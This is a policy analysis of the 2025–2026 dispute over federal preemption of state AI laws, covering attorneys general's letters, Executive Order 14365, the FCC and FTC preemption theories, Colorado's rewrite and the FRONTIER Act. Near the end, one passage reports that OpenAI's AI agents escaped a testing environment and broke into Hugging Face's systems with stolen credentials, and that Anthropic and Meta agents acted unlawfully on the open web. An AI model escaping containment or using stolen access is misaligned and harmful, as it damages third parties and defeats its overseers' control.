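Six states that signed the May letter did not sign this one: Arkansas, Colorado, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. Idaho and the Northern Mariana Islands were new signatories. Nevada signed both letters, although the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) web page for the second mistakenly gives the abbreviation for Nebraska. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI laws* attributed the letter to 35 states and the District of Columbia, counting the territories as states.

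Every Democratic state attorney general except Colorado's signed, so the decline was mostly among Republicans. The absence of five Republicans does not show that they had come to support preemption. Cohen Seglias points out that Tim Griffin of Arkansas had praised the removal of the first ban in July, though that does not establish what he thought of the second. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, publicly opposed the new attempt.

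Idaho's Republican attorney general, Raúl Labrador, said he would "never support the federal government telling a state" how to protect its citizens within the framework of the Constitution. He cited Idaho's ban on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which had already led to a felony conviction, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Attorneys general in Washington and Idaho object to latest attempt*. The House's May text exempted laws with criminal penalties, probably including this one, but Labrador could not know whether the November version would do the same.

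### Weiser's conditional acceptance of preemption

Phil Weiser of Colorado, a Democrat who had co-led the May letter, wrote to the House and Senate leaders on his own. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*, he said he was writing separately to emphasize parts of the joint letter and to add views from his experience in Colorado. He joined his colleagues in urging Congress to reject a "blanket and broad moratorium". He did not explain why Colorado had not signed the joint letter.

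Weiser also conceded much of the industry's argument about conflicting state laws. Quoting his own earlier warning, he wrote that state action risked creating "a patchwork quilt of obligations and unnecessary and burdensome costs". His example was Colorado's law against AI discrimination, which he said imposed costs on those who use AI for tasks like hiring. He thought the law had "much room for improvement" and had asked the legislature to revise it. The concession carries some weight because his office would enforce the law.

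Weiser thought states should improve their bad laws while Congress wrote a federal framework. He wanted federal rules that were enforceable, flexible and suited to the risks AI poses in each sector. He would let a "robust and protective" framework preempt state authority "in most areas", provided state attorneys general could enforce its standards. He traced this view to 2019, when he called for a federal privacy law that attorneys general could enforce. In the remarks he quoted from that year, he mentioned the difficulty of complying with inconsistent laws but did not say that federal law should displace them.

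Weiser would accept federal preemption of some state laws in exchange for adequate federal ones. In a letter dated November 21, California Attorney General Rob Bonta (2025) instead wanted any federal AI law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that states could keep stricter rules. Suppose Congress required chatbot companies to verify users' ages, and California wanted a stricter method. Bonta's approach would let California keep its rule. Under Weiser's, California would probably have to drop it, but its attorney general could still sue companies that broke the federal rule.

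Both men could oppose the moratorium because it met neither man's conditions, but their disagreement would matter if Congress offered a serious federal law. Weiser also did not say how strong a framework had to be to justify preemption, so a company and an attorney general could both endorse his principle and still disagree about a particular bill.

Weiser was more definite about the danger of a broad ban, which he thought might give companies immunity for harm they caused with AI. He compared that immunity to Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from much of the liability for what their users post. Social media companies were invoking Section 230 against state lawsuits over children's mental health, and Weiser argued that Congress had adopted it for very different purposes.

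### The case for a national standard

Trump's case was mainly about economic growth and China. He wrote that state "overregulation" threatened investment in AI, and that without one federal standard China would "easily catch us in the AI race". He also accused some states of trying to embed "DEI ideology" in AI models. The White House made similar arguments in a draft executive order, which cited more than 1,000 state bills and criticized the laws of California and Colorado.

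Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, made a more developed argument. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) proposed that states police harmful uses of AI while Congress regulates the design, construction and performance of models. Perault also argued that differing state rules would hurt startups most, because they would have to take engineers away from building their products. In *Who Regulates AI?*, a discussion the firm published later in 2025, Kevin Frazier compared this division to the rules for cars, saying that California can set its own speed limits but that chaos would follow if it redesigned the engine of every car.

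This is a stronger argument than the count of bills because it identifies which laws are likely to cause national problems. But it does not justify a ban as broad as the May moratorium, which the firm had supported, because the moratorium also covered many laws on the use of AI. Frazier himself said that the "vast majority" of the roughly 1,100 state bills were narrow and dealt with matters that states traditionally regulate.

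The line between use and development is also hard to apply to chatbots. A state that prosecutes a scammer for cloning a voice is plainly regulating a use. A rule about how a chatbot must respond to a suicidal child affects how the product performs, which Perault would leave to Congress. He also wanted federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to lead enforcement, whereas Weiser would accept preemption only if the states had a role.

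OpenAI's proposal was narrower. In an October filing with the White House's science office, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, proposed preempting state laws on the safety and security of the most advanced models for companies that partner with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. Lehane wrote that the federal government should have the "singular" leadership role on national security, but that states could experiment with policies on child safety, AI education and workforce training.

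That would have left many of the laws on the attorneys general's list in place. But the partnerships would be voluntary, and Lehane argued that federal regulation should not get ahead of technical standards that were "still nascent". A company might therefore escape binding state safety rules before binding federal ones existed. The attorneys general saw the same problem, on a larger scale, in the moratorium.

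Google had asked the White House in March to preempt what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on developing advanced models. Meta also complained about the growing number of state laws in a September statement to CIO Dive. It put "tens of millions" of dollars into a political committee supporting state candidates of both parties, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). Meta was trying to influence state legislatures while other companies pressed Congress to override them.

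The attorneys general replied that there was no national standard to replace the state laws. Jackson, in a statement from the North Carolina Department of Justice, said that Congress should not "block the states from stepping up" when it had created no real safeguards of its own. On competition with other countries, the joint letter said a moratorium "would put us behind" by preventing states from keeping up with the technology. The attorneys general's argument about the lack of federal rules was stronger than their claim that a ban would weaken American leadership, for which they had little evidence.

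Bonta answered the innovation argument by noting that California was home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies worldwide. That suggests regulation and a successful industry can coexist, but some of the state's most important AI rules were not due to take effect until 2026, so the industry's size in 2025 could not show how they would affect it.

The attorneys general disagreed about how much of a problem conflicting state laws were. Six of them, including Bonta, had told Senate leaders in June that concerns about a patchwork were overstated because states build on one another's laws, according to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025). Weiser thought conflicting laws did impose real costs, but he still opposed the ban.

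### How the attempt ended

On December 2, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that the White House was looking for language that "preserves states' rights", but that both sides were "kind of dug in". Scalise told reporters the same day that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban and that Republicans were looking at other options. The Senate approved the final NDAA on December 17, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), and it became law that month. Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) describes a whole title of the act on AI and other emerging technologies, so Congress was willing to legislate on AI in the defense bill.

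It is hard to say how much the attorneys general's letter contributed to the ban's failure, because leaders of the Armed Services committees in both chambers were already wary of the ban five days before the letter. Most Democrats, several Republican governors and more than 270 state legislators also opposed it. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported on December 1 that congressional leaders would not let the dispute block the defense bill. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July had put members on record, but this time the ban's supporters gave up before any vote. By December 5 the White House was again considering the executive order it had paused in November.

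## The executive order, federal agencies and the bills of 2026

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and withhold money from states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the agencies had to work through lawsuits, grant conditions and new readings of old statutes. Attorneys general, most of them Democrats, told two agencies that they lacked the power to override state law. In Congress, the leading House proposal changed from a three-year ban on some state AI laws in June 2026 to a version in November that would let stricter state laws stand. It had not become law by the end of November.

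### What Trump told the agencies to do

Trump repeated his November complaints about conflicting state rules and "ideological bias" in AI models. He also complained that some state laws regulated conduct beyond the state's borders. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out five main tasks:

- The Justice Department was to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws.
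- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It had to include any that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- Commerce was also to issue a notice, within the same 90 days, making states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money from the BEAD broadband program, meaning money not needed to build networks.
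- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to open a proceeding within 90 days of the list, on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain within 90 days when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

Commerce's list has no legal effect on the laws it names, but two of the other steps depend on it. A state with a law on the list could lose broadband money, and the list's publication starts the FCC's 90-day period. The task force can sue over any state AI law, whether or not it is listed.

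Agencies also had to consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it. For an attorney general, the agreement would work much like the 2025 moratorium, but only in states that signed and only while they received the money.

Trump also asked his advisers to recommend legislation, but told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI, among other subjects. These exemptions cover only the recommendation, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law. The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026.

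### The legal theories behind the order

An executive order instructs federal officials, and it can displace state law only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. Congress had passed no statute giving Trump power over state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order is consistent with this view, since it directs the task force to challenge state laws in court and asks Congress for a national standard.

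One of the administration's theories is that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts have long read Congress's power over that commerce as an implied limit on the states. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law that mostly affected farms in other states, and declined to adopt a general rule against state laws with out-of-state effects. An AI law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike would probably survive such a challenge unless its burden on commerce was plainly excessive.

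The administration could also argue that disclosure laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. This argument may be somewhat persuasive against broad reporting duties, but courts are more tolerant of rules that require companies to state plain facts, such as telling customers they are talking to a chatbot.

The broadband condition raises a different problem, because the Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on federal grants to states clearly, and Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created BEAD in 2021. Before Trump's order, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a similar condition. Trump's condition applies only as far as federal law allows, so a state that lost money could ask a court whether federal law allows it at all.

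The remaining theory is that existing federal law preempts some state AI laws. With no general federal AI statute, the administration turned to laws on telecommunications and consumer deception.

### The attorneys general and the FCC

The FCC had already asked in September 2025, before the order, whether state limits on AI were "effectively prohibiting" companies from providing wireline telecommunications. Section 253 of the Communications Act bars state laws that have this effect. Twenty-three attorneys general replied on December 17 that the FCC had no authority over the subject (Arizona, California and other states, *Reply Comments*, 2025).

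Two of the 23 attorneys general listed in the filing, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Derek Brown of Utah, were Republicans. The California Attorney General's release *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) says that Bonta "joined 23 attorneys general", but the 23 listed include California.

The attorneys general based their main argument on the statute's distinction between "telecommunications", which carries a user's information from one point to another without changing it, and an "information service", which generates, stores or processes information. They said AI is an information service, like shopping sites and ride-hailing apps. A federal appeals court held in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it cannot regulate.

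They added that even a law affecting telecommunications must "materially inhibit" competition before Section 253 preempts it, and that the FCC had neither identified an AI law that did so nor defined AI. They argued that if the FCC could preempt state oversight of anything that used AI, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations.

The argument is strong for chatbots and hiring software, but weaker for AI that a phone company uses inside its own network, such as the call routing and spam detection mentioned by INCOMPAS, a telecommunications trade group. The attorneys general quoted only part of the definition of an information service. The rest excludes capabilities used to manage or operate a telecommunications system, so a state law that restricted how a carrier's software routes calls might come within Section 253. But that would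 not help the FCC against the laws the attorneys general listed, which cover subjects such as deepfakes and rent-setting.

Nineteen states, including California and Colorado, made the same case in *Reply Comments* (2026), filed on January 15 in a parallel proceeding on wireless service. Tennessee took part again, but Utah did not. The FCC had asked the public to "provide legal theories" for its authority, and the states called this an attempt to "crowdsource" a power that Congress had never granted. That criticism is more rhetorical than legal, because agencies often invite comment on their authority. The states' main objection would apply more directly to the disclosure standard in Trump's order, which would cover AI developers rather than phone companies.

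### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

The FTC's statement was due in March 2026. On July 1 the commission voted 2–0 to seek public comment by July 31 on its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices and is the federal counterpart of the states' UDAP laws.

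*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the reasoning. AI companies lead customers to believe that their systems aim for accurate answers, so a company that steers a model toward some other goal without saying so deceives those customers, even if it does so to obey a state law. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with Section 5, and federal law displaces it by implication, although the FTC Act contains no preemption clause.

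However, the FTC also accepts disclosure as a cure for deception. A company could adjust its model to comply with a state discrimination law, tell users prominently that it has done so, and comply with both state and federal law. Arnold & Porter point out that the FTC might then argue that the state law is an "obstacle" to federal purposes because such adjustments are hard to disclose fully. A court would have to adopt a very broad definition of deception to accept that argument. The FTC would also be pressing companies to describe their models' aims, which conflicts somewhat with the order's objection that states compel AI companies to disclose too much.

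Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell filed a comment on July 31 for herself and 20 colleagues, all Democrats (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026). They agreed with the FTC that AI companies should answer for false claims about accuracy. But they said that no model is neutral, because developers choose the training data and then adjust the results, for example to stop models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

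The attorneys general went too far in saying that adjustments to comply with discrimination law do not reduce accuracy. A lender's model may predict repayment slightly less well after the lender adjusts it to approve different groups at similar rates. They make a better argument about what customers expect. An employer that buys a hiring tool presumably expects it to be lawful, and federal agencies have themselves penalized companies for unlawful tools. The attorneys general cite a $365,000 settlement that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reached in 2023 with a company whose software automatically rejected older applicants.

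The attorneys general quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), which held that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. They concluded that only Congress or a court could declare a state law preempted. The FTC could still make its argument in a lawsuit, but a policy statement would not bind the judge. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal.

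### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the only state law that Trump named in the order. The act gave AI companies broad duties to avoid discriminatory outcomes, including some that arose from a customer's foreseeable use of their products. Trump said the law might "force AI models to produce false results". Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it.

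No court had ruled on the suits when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, 2026. It relies mainly on notices, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuits may have led the legislature to act sooner, since a state that replaces a challenged law can often avoid defending it. But Colorado's leaders were considering changes before Trump signed the order, and Weiser had publicly asked for them. These events therefore do not show that federal pressure caused the rewrite, or that other states would react the same way. The rewrite also left the administration's legal theories untested.

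Colorado's revision of its AI law did not satisfy the federal government. Seven weeks later the FTC used the revised law as its main example of a statute that federal law might displace, because developers could still be liable for discrimination by their customers.

### From a three-year ban to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte, a Republican, had helped draft the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan, a Democrat, had opposed it. Their draft would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

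The draft met some of the attorneys general's objections to the moratorium because it covered the development of models rather than AI in general and came with federal rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents, along with protection for whistleblowers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

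Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and focuses on catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for yearly independent audits.

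The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The summary does not mention a three-year limit. A savings clause would keep generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people that use AI, and laws protecting minors, so most of the laws the attorneys general listed in 2025 would probably survive.

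The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and to sue developers for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. But the Justice Department would have priority. A state would normally have to notify it before suing, and a federal suit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. Even so, the bill came close to what Weiser had said in 2025 he could accept.

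### The letters after the OpenAI incident

A week before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported that an unknown party was attacking its systems. OpenAI soon admitted that its AI agents were responsible. They had escaped a testing environment and broken in with stolen credentials. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open web and acted unlawfully.

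Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August. In September, a different group wrote to Congress. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists 26 signatories, who wanted Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigation of incidents, company safety officials who are free from pressure to make a profit, and international cooperation to manage the pace of AI development and prevent "harmful superintelligence". They also wanted a ban on preempting state laws and "full authority" for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

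Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican state attorney general to sign the September letter. Eleven Republicans had signed the November 2025 letter, but those who did not sign this time may still oppose preemption. The 2025 letters mostly asked Congress to leave state laws alone, which a Republican who dislikes regulation can support on grounds of state power, while the September letter asked for a large federal program to regulate AI companies. The August letter shows that some Republicans were also concerned about OpenAI's conduct.

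Weiser also signed the September letter, although ten months earlier he had been willing to accept preemption "in most areas." He may have changed his mind or thought the other demands mattered more.

### Floor preemption and New York's 72-hour rule

On November 19, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to what she called "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The bill as introduced would bar states from adding stricter duties in the three areas it covers.

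New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act as introduced also sets a 72-hour deadline, but developers would report to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The table compares how New York's rule would fare, assuming Trahan's revision keeps the federal deadline.

| | New York's 72-hour rule | Federal reporting duty | A stricter 24-hour state rule |
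|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 House moratorium | Unenforceable for ten years | None | Unenforceable for ten years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (ceiling) | Probably displaced | 72 hours | Displaced |
| Trahan's proposal (floor) | Stands if more protective than federal law | 72 hours | Stands |

Under the moratorium, a developer that lost control of a model would not have had to report it to New York or any federal agency. New York's reporting rule applies only to AI and carries no criminal penalty, so neither of the House exceptions would have applied.

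Under the ceiling, the developer would still have to report within 72 hours, and New York's attorney general could opt in to see the report and sue over a missing one. New York could no longer shorten the deadline or require reports of incidents outside the federal definition. The state might argue that its rule is not a "new" obligation because it adopted the rule before the federal bill, but Trahan's office named the RAISE Act as a target. The attorney general could still use the state's UDAP law against a developer that hid an incident while advertising its model as safe.

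When both deadlines are 72 hours, New York's rule is no stricter than the floor on timing, so its survival might depend on which incidents it covers or when the 72 hours begin. A court or an agency would have to decide whether a law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as "more protective." California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report most incidents, so its deadline would probably be preempted.

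A federal floor would come close to the ban on preemption that the attorneys general requested in September, and to Bonta's position in 2025. It would do less for companies, because they complained about strict state laws that differ from one another, and a floor would displace only laws weaker than the federal standard.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, with no later action as of September. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control.
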